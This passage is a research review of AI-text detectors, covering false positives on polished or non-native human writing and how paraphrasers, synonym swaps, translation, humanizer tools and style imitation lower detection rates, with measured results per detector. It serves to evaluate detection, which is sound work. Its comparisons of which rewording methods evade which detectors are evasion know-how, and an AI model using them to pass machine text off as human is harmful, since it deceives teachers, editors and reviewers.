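The low rates for dialect and learner text also help test another explanation, that classifiers flag whatever looks unlike their training data. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) attributes a trained classifier's 43% false-positive rate to this kind of overfitting. Smirnov replies that scripted dialogue, which is predictable but was not in the training data, was flagged 72% of the time. That result fits either explanation, because the dialogue was both predictable and unfamiliar. Dialect is a better test because it is unfamiliar but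 unpredictable. The detector rarely flagged it at the calibrated threshold, but it flagged 46.5% of the Hinglish texts at the default threshold, so overfitting may still play some part.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT largely avoid penalising formal prose, as their scores of 0.454 and 0.328 show. Smirnov argues that they miss more machine text as a result. At the same false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 15.9% of text from unseen models, while a classifier built on a trained representation caught 96.6%. How much they miss must depend heavily on the test, since Binoculars caught 74% of machine texts in Shill and Nandi's study. A detector that doesn't penalise formal writing can also still make many false accusations. Fast-DetectGPT, in its standard configuration, flagged about a quarter of the academic manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested.

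### When AI polishing makes human writing look machine-written

Studies disagree on whether AI polishing makes detectors more likely to flag human writing. In Liang and colleagues' 2023 study, the false-positive rate for the TOEFL essays fell from 61% to 12% after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary. Later studies of polishing mostly find a sharp rise, as we would expect if correcting a text makes it more typical.

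In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 human texts written before language models were in wide use and had five models polish them to varying degrees. They discarded versions that strayed too far from the original meaning and ran the rest through 12 detectors, each set to its most accurate threshold. One detector, GLTR, flagged 6.8% of the originals and 40.9% of the versions GPT-4o produced when told to make extremely minor changes. When Llama-2, an older and smaller model, did the same light polishing, the commercial detector ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

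For *ChatGPT-polished writing boosts the risk of human-authored manuscripts being miscredited* (2025), Wang, Jairath and colleagues collected short research letters from a dermatology journal, 58 by authors in China, Korea and Japan and a similar number by authors in the United States, all published in 2020 or 2024. They then asked GPT-4o to improve the letters' readability and flow. GPTZero classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human. It flagged 75% to 85% of the polished versions, though only 15% to 25% with high confidence. Originality.AI gave similar results.

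Shue, Jairath and Hu stress in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (2025) that the flagging rate after polishing was about the same whatever the authors' language background. They were answering *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (2025), in which Du and Koga object that an American address is weak evidence of someone's first language. Du and Koga also noticed that even before polishing, GPTZero was less often highly confident that the non-native authors' letters were human. Shue and colleagues suggest that some of those authors may already have been using early GPT models, which seems unlikely for letters published in 2020.

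Scientific abstracts show the same jump. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of a set of abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%.

These flags are not clearly mistakes, since a language model did choose some of the words, but a flag is little use to a teacher or editor if it can't distinguish a human text polished by a model from a generated one. Several detectors in Saha and Feizi's study flagged texts at nearly the same rate however much a model had contributed. One flagged 48% of texts after minor polishing and 52% after major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% when the polishing model was told to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was told to change 75%.

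The reversal probably comes partly from how the researchers worded their requests. In 2023 they asked for a native speaker's word choices, which brought in rarer words and raised perplexity. A request for readability and flow seems likely to lower it by replacing odd phrasing with conventional phrasing. Wang and colleagues report no perplexities, so this is a guess for their letters. But the 2023 study shows that the request can determine whether false positives rise or fall, because asking ChatGPT to *simplify* the American essays raised their false-positive rate with the same seven detectors. Newer detectors can't be the whole explanation, because light polishing also caused a jump in the text flagged by GLTR, which scores raw predictability much as many of the 2023 detectors did.

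Changes in the detectors probably explain part of the difference between the results of the 2023 study and the dermatology study. Both tested GPTZero and Originality.AI, but the products had changed in between. A classifier trained on recent machine text may recognise a model's style even where the individual words are hard to predict.

The best evidence for this comes from *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which tested detectors on reviews that people had written and a language model had polished. After another automated rewrite meant to make the reviews sound human, GPTZero flagged 65.6% of them, far more than before, and Pangram flagged slightly more. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and log-likelihood classified them all as human. The texts were the same, so the difference must come from the detectors. The rewriting probably made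 the wording less predictable but left other traces of a machine.

The polishing model matters too, but it doesn't help explain the reversal. In Saha and Feizi's study, detectors flagged an average of 45% of texts after the lightest polishing by Llama-2 and 25% to 32% after the same polishing by newer models. If newer models leave fewer traces, polishing should have become safer since 2023. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) also finds large differences between polishers. GPT-4o, used as the detector, correctly classified 99.2% of human articles before polishing. Its accuracy fell to 97.3% after Mistral polished a quarter of the text and to 87.0% after LLaMA-3 70B did.

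Finally, detectors initially flagged most of the TOEFL essays, so that rate had a lot of room to fall, but they flagged almost none of the dermatology letters, so that rate had almost no room to fall. Running both kinds of request on the same essays, with old and new detectors, would separate these explanations.

### How far one cause explains both errors

For detectors that score only raw predictability, it is about as well established as it could be that both errors have the same cause. Text that becomes less predictable must look more human to these detectors, and predictable human text must look machine-written. Shill and Nandi's synonym test shows the effect on both kinds of text. The substitutions lowered the AUROC of log-likelihood by 0.238. They moved the average machine text towards the human side by 0.93 of the original gap between the two groups, and the average human text by 0.77.

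For the comparison methods, the same cause explains missed machine text much better than false accusations against human writers. Synonyms lowered Binoculars' AUROC by 0.181 and moved the scores of machine text by 0.74 of the gap, compared with 0.30 for human text. But Binoculars has no general bias against formal writing, and Hans and colleagues found that it correctly classified 99.67% of essays by learners of English. Correcting the essays' grammar did not change that figure, although the same kind of change raised scores in Smirnov's classifier.

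Trained classifiers show nearly the opposite pattern. Typicality is a plausible cause of many of their false positives, at least in public detectors faced with unfamiliar models. Yet swapping in synonyms lowered the AUROC of the two classifiers that Shill and Nandi tested by only 0.008 and 0.028. If these detectors depended on the predictability of individual words, the drop should have been much larger. A simple classifier using the internal signal that Smirnov describes also kept an AUROC of at least 0.997 when the machine texts were paraphrased or had synonyms swapped in, although these texts came from a benchmark that was also in the training data. So even if Smirnov is right about why classifiers flag formal writers, it doesn't follow that simple rewording gets past classifiers for the same reason.

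Commercial detectors are the hardest to judge. Al Ali and colleagues ran one, Plagramme, on the essays from the 2023 study. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, but its scores had almost no correlation with perplexity (between 0 and 0.04), so something other than plain predictability was causing the false positives. The cause could be a form of internal typicality like the one Smirnov found, but testing that would require access to the detector's internal representation, which the company keeps private.

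## How far does rewording lower detection rates?

A single pass of rewording can make a detector miss nearly all the machine-written text it would otherwise catch, or very little of it. In 2023, a model trained to paraphrase cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70% to below 5%. In a 2026 test, the same model lowered Binoculars' detection rate only from 74% to 68%. Both results are at a 1% false-positive rate, and both detectors are openly available.

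### The first large test

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues built a paraphraser that rewords whole paragraphs rather than single sentences. They had three language models write 300-token passages that either continued a Wikipedia article or answered a question at length. The paraphraser then reworded each passage once, without feedback from the detectors.

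The best-known result is for DetectGPT on Wikipedia passages written by the largest GPT-2 model. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 70.3% of the original passages, but only 28.7% after the lightest of four levels of rewording and 4.6% after the heaviest. The rewording mostly preserved the meaning. By an automatic measure, 94% of the most heavily reworded passages were closer in meaning to their originals than two human translations of the same paragraph typically are to each other.

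Several of the detectors missed most machine-written text even before it was reworded. Still at a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's classifier caught 21.6% of the same GPT-2 passages and GPTZero caught 13.9%. DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of passages from OPT-13B, a larger model, and none from GPT-3.5, the newest model tested. To measure any effect on GPT-3.5, Krishna and colleagues had to loosen DetectGPT's threshold to a 20% false-positive rate, where rewording cut detection from 26.5% to 4.5%. DetectGPT's widely quoted fall from 70.3% to 4.6% therefore applies to text from GPT-2, which was already four years old.

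Rewording also didn't always help text escape detection. OpenAI's classifier caught 40.5% of GPT-3.5's answers to questions before rewording and 38.1% after the heaviest rewording. RankGen, a model designed to score how well a passage continues a prompt, flagged more of the GPT-2 passages after rewording (28.5%, up from 13.5%). Later studies found the same effect in good detectors, but Krishna and colleagues treated it as an oddity of one poor detector and thought it happened because the reworded passages were worse continuations.

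### Wider tests in 2024

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) made rewording with the 2023 paraphraser a standard test. It contains over six million texts from 11 language models in eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes and poetry. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues set thresholds at a 5% false-positive rate, which is looser than Krishna and colleagues' 1%, so the detection rates aren't directly comparable.

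At a 5% false positive rate, paraphrasing lowered GLTR's detection rate from 62.6% to 47.2% but barely changed that of Binoculars (79.6% before, 80.3% after). It raised the rate of a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text from 56.7% to 72.9%. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the paraphraser made the texts more like the classifier's training examples, because it is built on a model from the same period as GPT-2 and RoBERTa that was trained on similar data. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the detection rate of Binoculars to 43.5% and raised that of the RoBERTa classifier to 79.4%.

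Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Detection Tools, Adversarial Techniques and Implications for Inclusivity in Higher Education*, tried simpler changes that a student might make. They took 15 short texts by GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, made 89 altered versions and ran them through seven detectors in September and October 2023. The detectors were right about 39.5% of the unaltered machine texts. Accuracy fell by 17.4 percentage points on the altered ones, to about 22%. (The abstract gives only the size of the drop, which is easy to mistake for the final accuracy.)

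This study didn't set a fixed false-positive rate, and it included only ten human-written texts. According to a library guide from the college SFCC, the detectors were 67% accurate on those texts. With so few texts, the study is weak evidence about any one technique, but its results fit the 2023 finding that detection was often poor even before rewording.

### The same paraphraser against newer detectors

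Shill and Nandi's test of openly available detectors is the most informative because they made the same changes to human and machine texts. They drew 720 machine and 1,440 human texts from each of two collections, RAID and DetectRL. They set each threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, using half of those texts to choose it and the other half to check it.

Their nine detectors include three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, which differ in the language model that supplies the probabilities. Lastde treats the probabilities of successive tokens as a time series and looks for patterns in how they vary. The RoBERTa classifier here is a different one from Dugan and colleagues', with ChatGPT's answers as its training data. These are the results on the RAID texts, where only the machine texts are reworded:

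| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, paraphrased | Caught at 1%, unaltered | Caught at 1%, paraphrased | Caught at 1%, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% | 23% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 38% | 26% | 11% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% | 9% |
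| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| Log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 23% | 7% | 9% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% | 17% |

All nine detectors caught fewer machine texts after paraphrasing. Binoculars' detection rate fell by only six percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 13). Log-likelihood and log-rank caught around 70% fewer machine texts than before, so detectors that score raw predictability are still about as fragile as the 2023 results suggest.

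Better detectors probably explain much of the improvement since 2023, but maybe not all of it. The fall to 4.6% came from the heaviest level of rewording, and the RAID texts may have changed less. Shill and Nandi didn't test the original DetectGPT, so no single experiment compares the old and new detectors on the same reworded texts.

For eight of the nine detectors, which language model wrote the text mattered more than any rewording. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT's text in one configuration, but 0.430, which is worse than chance, on text from the older model MPT in another. That gap is about three times the loss from swapping in synonyms, the most damaging change to the text. A test that uses only chatbots will therefore make Binoculars look much better than one that includes older models, however the text is altered afterwards. It is hard to say how well the detectors would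 do on text from the newest models, since both collections date from 2024.

### How AUROC can rise while detection falls

For five of the nine detectors, paraphrasing raised AUROC but lowered detection at the strict threshold. Binoculars caught fewer texts even though its AUROC rose by 0.081, and both changes were statistically significant. The two measures can move in opposite directions because they depend on different parts of the score range.

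AUROC improves if a machine text's score rises from very low to middling, because the text then scores higher than more of the human texts. The detection rate at 1% false positives does not change, because the text is still below the threshold.

Suppose a detector scores 100 human texts, of which 50 get 0.1, 33 get 0.4, 16 get 0.7 and one gets 0.8. The threshold is 0.8, so the detector flags one human text in 100. Ten machine texts have the following scores before and after paraphrasing:

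| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machine scores | seven at 0.9, three at 0.2 | six at 0.9, four at 0.6 |
| Human–machine pairs in the right order | 850 of 1,000 | 932 of 1,000 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Caught at 1% false positives | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The whole rise in AUROC comes from three texts that the detector had scored as clearly human and now scores as slightly suspicious. One text that it used to catch now scores below the threshold, and someone deciding whether to accuse a student would notice only that change.

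The real scores seem to have changed in a similar way. Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the scores of machine texts more uniform. The texts that gained were probably from models like MPT, whose texts Binoculars had rated as human before paraphrasing.

This may also explain why Dugan and colleagues found no loss for Binoculars with the same paraphraser and the same collection. Their 5% threshold is looser, so more middling scores exceed it. In the invented example, lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch seven machine texts before paraphrasing and all ten after, but it would also flag 17 of the 100 human texts.

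### The paraphraser's signature

The low scores probably rose because the paraphraser is itself a language model, and its wording has recognisable patterns. Rewording replaces some traces of the original model with traces of the paraphraser. This can make a text easier to catch if the detector is good at spotting the paraphraser.

If that is right, the paraphraser should make human texts look machine-written too, and it did. Binoculars flagged 14% of the reworded human texts at the threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, and the three versions of Fast-DetectGPT flagged between 7% and 20%. When Shill and Nandi compared reworded machine texts with reworded human texts, the rise in AUROC disappeared. Binoculars scored 0.81, down from 0.85 on unaltered text, and the other eight detectors also scored lower. The apparent improvement had come from recognising the paraphraser's rewording, which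 does not show whether a human or a machine wrote the draft.

Translating the DetectRL texts into another language and back had an even larger effect on RADAR. Its AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956 when only the machine texts were translated, but fell to 0.554, close to chance, when the human texts were too. RADAR also flagged 37% of the translated human texts. That is worrying for people who draft in their first language and use translation software, though their texts are translated only once.

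Shill and Nandi also tried to use the signature to help the detector, by paraphrasing every document before scoring it. They reasoned that someone could craft a text to get past a detector but couldn't control how a paraphraser would then change it. But in a test on 100 human and 100 machine texts, with five paraphrases of each, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphraser had removed much of the difference between the human and machine texts.

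Some paraphrasers make machine-written text easier to detect, while others make it harder. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) compared several on machine-written Reddit comments. The 2023 paraphraser raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83, and a model that rewrites text in a given author's style raised it to 0.92. Paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary chatbot model, lowered Binoculars' AUROC to 0.68 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.71 to 0.59.

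The GPT-4o-mini result is probably the most relevant to schools, since a student is more likely to ask a chatbot to reword an essay than to run a research model from 2023. It also limits how widely Shill and Nandi's title for this finding, "Paraphrasing no longer evades most detectors", applies. They tested only one paraphraser, whose output may by now be unusually easy to detect. However, the Reddit results are only AUROCs, so they don't show how many comments a detector would catch at a strict threshold.

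Traces of the original model can also survive rewording. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested a detector that compares a text's writing style with that of 100 samples from the language model that wrote the draft. It measures style using a network trained to tell human authors apart regardless of topic. The detector's AUROC was 0.98 on unaltered comments and stayed between 0.87 and 0.99 through all the kinds of rewriting above. A control that used the same 100 samples but compared meaning instead of style mostly scored between 0.69 and 0.75, so the samples alone don't explain the result. But a teacher checking an essay doesn't normally know which model might have written it, let alone have 100 comparable samples.

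McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, used much simpler methods and still found traces of machine writing after rewording. They trained classifiers on short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech, treating each language model as an author with its own style. They report F1, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and they don't fix a false-positive rate. The 2023 paraphraser lowered the F1 of the simplest classifier from 0.99 to 0.76. The F1 of another classifier, which used a neural network's representation of the text, fell from 0.99 to 0.85.

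An F1 of 0.76 is not far above the 0.67 a detector would get by flagging every text in an evenly split test. Still, some traces of the original model evidently remained after rewording, at least in passages of 300 to 500 words. McGovern and colleagues expect their classifiers to do worse in practice, where people tend to rewrite a generated paragraph sentence by sentence.

### Replacing words instead of rephrasing

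Swapping in synonyms lowered Binoculars' detection rate far more than the paraphraser did. At 1% false positives, the rate fell from 74% to 30%, and the rate for the strongest version of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 69% to 22%. The paraphraser's fluent text still consists of words that a language model would be likely to choose, unlike swapped-in synonyms. The swaps also don't make human writing look machine-written to the likelihood-based detectors, which flagged at most 0.3% of human texts with synonyms swapped in.

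Detection rates fell much less for the two trained classifiers, from 24% to 16% for RADAR and from 23% to 17% for the RoBERTa classifier. Shill and Nandi explain that classifiers respond to broader patterns of word choice and style, which a few synonyms leave mostly intact.

Binoculars caught 30% of the machine texts after the substitutions, more than either trained classifier caught before them. The classifiers' detection rates were stable mainly at a level where they missed three-quarters of machine texts, so among these detectors a trained classifier is not the safer choice against rewording.

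### Rewording a human draft

Most of these tests used machine-written drafts, but Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, also had machines reword drafts by people. They collected 1,800 human texts, split equally between news, stories and general web writing, and used four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each human text, each model wrote a new text on the same topic, reworded its own text, and separately reworded the human one. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged at a 1% false-positive rate.

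| Detector | Machine text | Machine text, reworded by the same model | Human text, reworded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

(Two older classifiers caught less than 3% in every column.)

When Perrone and Romano asked models to reword their own text without changing its meaning, the detection rate fell by at most 13 percentage points. Liang and colleagues saw a much larger drop in 2023, but they had asked ChatGPT to revise its own essays in more elevated language. A model's plain rewrite of its own text is likely to remain typical of that model.

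The detectors flagged far fewer of the reworded human texts than of the reworded machine texts, even though a language model produced the final wording of both. But the models also changed the human drafts more. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete rewrite), the human drafts averaged 0.60 and the machine drafts 0.35. The experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the draft from the effect of how much the model changed it, so Perrone and Romano don't conclude that detectors pick up the origin of the ideas or the structure of the draft.

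In Perrone and Romano's study, Binoculars flagged 15.1% of reworded human texts, close to the 14% that Shill and Nandi found for human texts after paraphrasing. Perrone and Romano count these texts as ones a detector should catch, so 15% is a very poor detection rate. Shill and Nandi count them as human, so 14% is a false-positive rate 14 times higher than intended. Which interpretation is right depends on the rules the writer had to follow. At a university that forbids any AI rewording, Binoculars would miss most of it, while at one that allows AI help with wording, it would wrongly flag about one in seven of the people who used that help.

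### Rewording designed to evade

A single pass of the 2023 paraphraser is now a fairly mild test. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, used a commercial rewording service that is advertised as able to get past detectors. They reworded 201 machine texts, mixed them with 201 human ones, and tested Binoculars, a RoBERTa classifier and a set of simple text features, such as average word length, separately and in combination.

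Rewording lowered Binoculars' F1 from 0.75 to 0.55 and the RoBERTa classifier's from 0.76 to 0.66. The best combination, which used all three detectors, fell from 0.81 to 0.67. These scores weren't measured at a fixed false-positive rate either. Flagging all 402 texts would have scored 0.67, so no detector or combination did noticeably better than that after the rewording.

Used on its own, Binoculars lost more to rewording than anything else Shportko and Verbitsky tested. They conclude that the strongest detectors lose the most, but Binoculars started slightly behind the RoBERTa classifier, so their results fit the narrower claim that Binoculars is vulnerable to this kind of rewording. The losses are approximate, since the scores before rewording seem to come from a much larger set of texts.

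Systems built to evade detection still defeat most openly available detectors. Shill and Nandi cite one from 2026 that cut the average detection rate to 0.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. Rivera Soto and colleagues built such a system that got past every detector they tried, including the one that measures style, as long as the detector had only one document to judge. With more documents from the same source, the machine's writing became distinguishable again.

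## Do commercial detectors trained on rewritten text hold up?

The best commercial detectors now catch nearly all text from a chatbot given a plain prompt, and they rarely flag human writing. Rewritten text is harder to catch, and results vary widely. In a 2025 test, Pangram missed at most 5% of any group of machine texts rewritten by a commercial tool, but in a 2026 test with a different rewriting tool, it missed more than 96%.

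### Training on reworded text

Developers can try to make a trained classifier resistant to rewording by adding reworded machine text to its training data. RADAR, one of the two open classifiers in Shill and Nandi's test, was an early attempt. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained a detector in competition with a paraphraser. A language model first wrote continuations of 160,000 human web texts. In each round of training, the paraphraser rewords some of these continuations and learns to produce versions that the detector rates as human. The detector then learns from the human texts, the machine texts and the paraphrases together. If $D(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that a person wrote text $x$, training reduces

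$$L = -\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_h)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(x_m))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(x_p))]$$

where $x_h$ is a human text, $x_m$ a machine text and $x_p$ a paraphrased machine text. Each human text comes with two machine texts, so Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 to balance the two sides.

The method worked on the models of the time. RADAR's average AUROC was 0.856 on unaltered text and 0.857 after GPT-3.5, which was not used in training, reworded the machine texts. Log-rank's AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.426, which is worse than chance. Hu and colleagues attribute RADAR's lower score on unaltered text to a trade-off with robustness. But when they raised $\lambda$ to 0.6 in one version, both scores improved, so the trade-off may not be strict.

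RADAR does poorly on text from newer models. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had more recent models rewrite 92 passages by US federal agencies in a stereotypical chatbot style. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the originals, RADAR caught 4% of the rewrites, about what random flagging would catch. It caught 5% after a further rewrite meant to make them look human. This is a hard test because people wrote the original passages, but training a detector against a paraphraser is not enough if it can't detect the model's writing before paraphrasing.

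Pangram's developers focused on reducing false accusations by repeatedly retraining their detector on human texts it had wrongly flagged. Emi and Spero found that adding random examples eventually stopped helping, because the detector already classified nearly all of them correctly. The wrongly flagged texts were among the few that could still improve it. To test the detector on unfamiliar writing, they kept all email out of the training data and ran the detector on emails from the energy company Enron. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them. After they added Enron emails to the training data, it made no errors on 1,000 others they had held back. This fits Smirnov's finding that developers can protect a group of writers by training on that group's writing.

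### Rewriting tools in the training data

Masrour, Emi and Spero (January 2025) extended this method to rewritten text in *DAMAGE*, a study of 19 tools. Three were paraphrasers, and the rest were sold as ways to make machine text pass as human. All three researchers work for Pangram, so they were comparing their own company's technology with its competitors'.

They sorted the tools into three tiers by output quality. The worst ones added invented citations, rows of question marks or sentences that made no sense. When GPT-4o was asked whether an original or its rewrite was more fluent, it chose the rewrite 26% of the time for the best tier and less than 3% for the worst.

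Masrour and colleagues then ran both human and machine documents through the best tier of tools and added the results to the training data with their original labels, so a human document stayed "human" even after a tool had rewritten it. This is a sensible way to deal with the paraphraser's signature. A detector trained on rewritten machine text but no rewritten human text could learn to recognise the tool, and would then flag anyone who used it on their own writing. If both classes contain the tool's traces, those traces no longer help tell them apart, and the detector has to rely on something that survives the rewriting.

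They tested the result on student essays, many by learners of English, and on machine-written counterparts. The baseline in this table is Pangram's method trained without rewritten text.

| Detector | Caught at 5% false positives, unaltered | Caught at 5% false positives, rewritten | Caught at default threshold, rewritten | False positives at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.27% |
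| DAMAGE | 100% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.40% |
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% | 34.5% | 1.47% |
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% | 5.40% |

Extra training on rewritten text raised detection of rewritten essays from 73% to 97% at the default threshold, mostly because the detector flagged more texts of every kind. Its false-positive rate rose more than twelvefold, so among 950 honest essays, false accusations would rise from about three to about 32. When both detectors have a 5% false-positive rate, the gain is only 2.6 percentage points, so lowering the threshold of the detector without the extra training would have achieved nearly as much.

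The baseline detector, which had never seen rewritten text, caught 96% of it, while Binoculars caught 28% at the same false-positive rate. Adding text from the poorer rewriting tools to the training data as well raised false positives at the default threshold to 6%, so the developers left it out.

Masrour and colleagues also built a rewriter specifically to evade their own detector, which still caught 93% of the rewritten text at the default threshold. This is encouraging, but it was a single proof of concept, and the team had no commercial reason to push the attack as far as possible.

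### An independent comparison

The best evidence from outside the industry is a University of Chicago working paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa classifier. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres (news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews) and had four language models write counterparts of similar length and content.

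At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the machine ones. Originality.ai flagged only 0.1% but missed up to 37%. The RoBERTa classifier, trained on GPT-2's output, flagged 95% of the human passages. (The paper's headline results are better, but they use a separate threshold for each genre, chosen on the same passages.)

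Passage length affected the results. On passages of under 50 words, GPTZero missed up to 20% of restaurant reviews and Pangram up to 7%. Originality.ai gave no score for some of these passages.

Jabarian and Imas also ran every machine passage through a commercial rewriting tool. Pangram then missed 0% to 5% of the rewritten passages, depending on the genre and the model. Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, a popular summary of the study, leaves these figures out, which makes GPTZero look much more dependable than it was.

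Jabarian and Imas propose comparing detectors under a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate that an institution will accept. This is like measuring the detection rate at 1% false positives, except that the institution chooses the percentage before comparing detectors. The table shows the share of unaltered machine text that each detector missed, as a range across the four models.

| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
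|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa classifier | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

GPTZero's false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because no human passage scored between those values. The only way to get below 0.5% was to flag nothing, so its 100% doesn't mean that it can't recognise machine text. This is a drawback for an institution that wants a very low false-positive rate, and an ordinary accuracy figure wouldn't show it.

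The paper also reports results for a cap of 0.01%, but its sample is too small for that because one wrongly flagged passage out of 1,992 is already 0.05%. The collection had no student essays, so a university would need to repeat the exercise with essays that it knows its own students wrote.

Other recent checks also found few errors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human texts from RAID and a set of new texts from recent models. But RAID is public, and Masrour and colleagues say they trained on part of it, so the human texts may not have been an entirely fair test.

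The false-positive rate also depends on how an institution treats uncertain verdicts. Both products can label a document "Mixed", meaning partly human and partly machine. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates when only a clear "AI" verdict counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "Mixed" verdicts and accepted lower-confidence ones.

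### Imitating a particular writer

In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether detectors could catch text in which a model imitates someone's style. It gathered 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, with five from each of 99 writers of blogs, fiction or scientific papers. For each writer, three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read the five passages and each wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote about the same topic from a short, plain request. This produced 297 imitations and 297 passages from plain requests.

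| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Style imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed, of 99 | 25 (25%) | 24 (24%) | 29 (29%) |

The detectors did about as well as any detector could on text from plain requests, and that text came from models much newer than those in most academic tests. Style imitations escaped detection much more often, especially in science, where Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower the overall miss rates to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

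One plausible reason is that these detectors recognise the usual style of chatbots. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared text from raw language models with text from the same models after post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants. The most accurate detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, also showed the largest differences in results between the two. A model imitating a scientist may show less of its usual style. Scientific prose is also fairly uniform, so it may give a detector fewer clues.

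Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand, so its results don't give miss rates for rewriting in general. Its human authors were established writers with a large body of published work, so their false-positive rate of zero is little evidence of the rate for teenagers or people writing in a second language. Their work was public before 2022, like the human texts in Pangram's training data, and may have been included in that data. Finding no errors in 495 passages is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author supplied five passages, which aren't independent of one another.

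### Experienced readers

Some people can match the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid five freelancers, all of whom often used language models for writing, to judge whether a person or a model had written each of 300 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model had written the other half to match their headlines. The freelancers' majority vote was wrong about only one article, which was machine-written.

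The articles came in five increasingly difficult sets. In one, a model had paraphrased the machine articles. In the hardest, the model o1-pro had instructions to avoid the signs of machine writing that the readers had listed. The table shows the share of machine articles caught in four of the sets, each of which contained 30.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding known signs |
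|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five readers | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 57% | 87% | 23% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60% | 73% | 7% |

Paraphrasing seems to have left many signs of machine writing for the readers to find. In their correct explanations, they mentioned typical machine vocabulary more often for the paraphrased articles (88%) than for the unaltered GPT-4o ones (70%). They also noticed other signs, such as quotations that all sounded alike. Unlike a score, these explanations give an accused writer specific claims to respond to.

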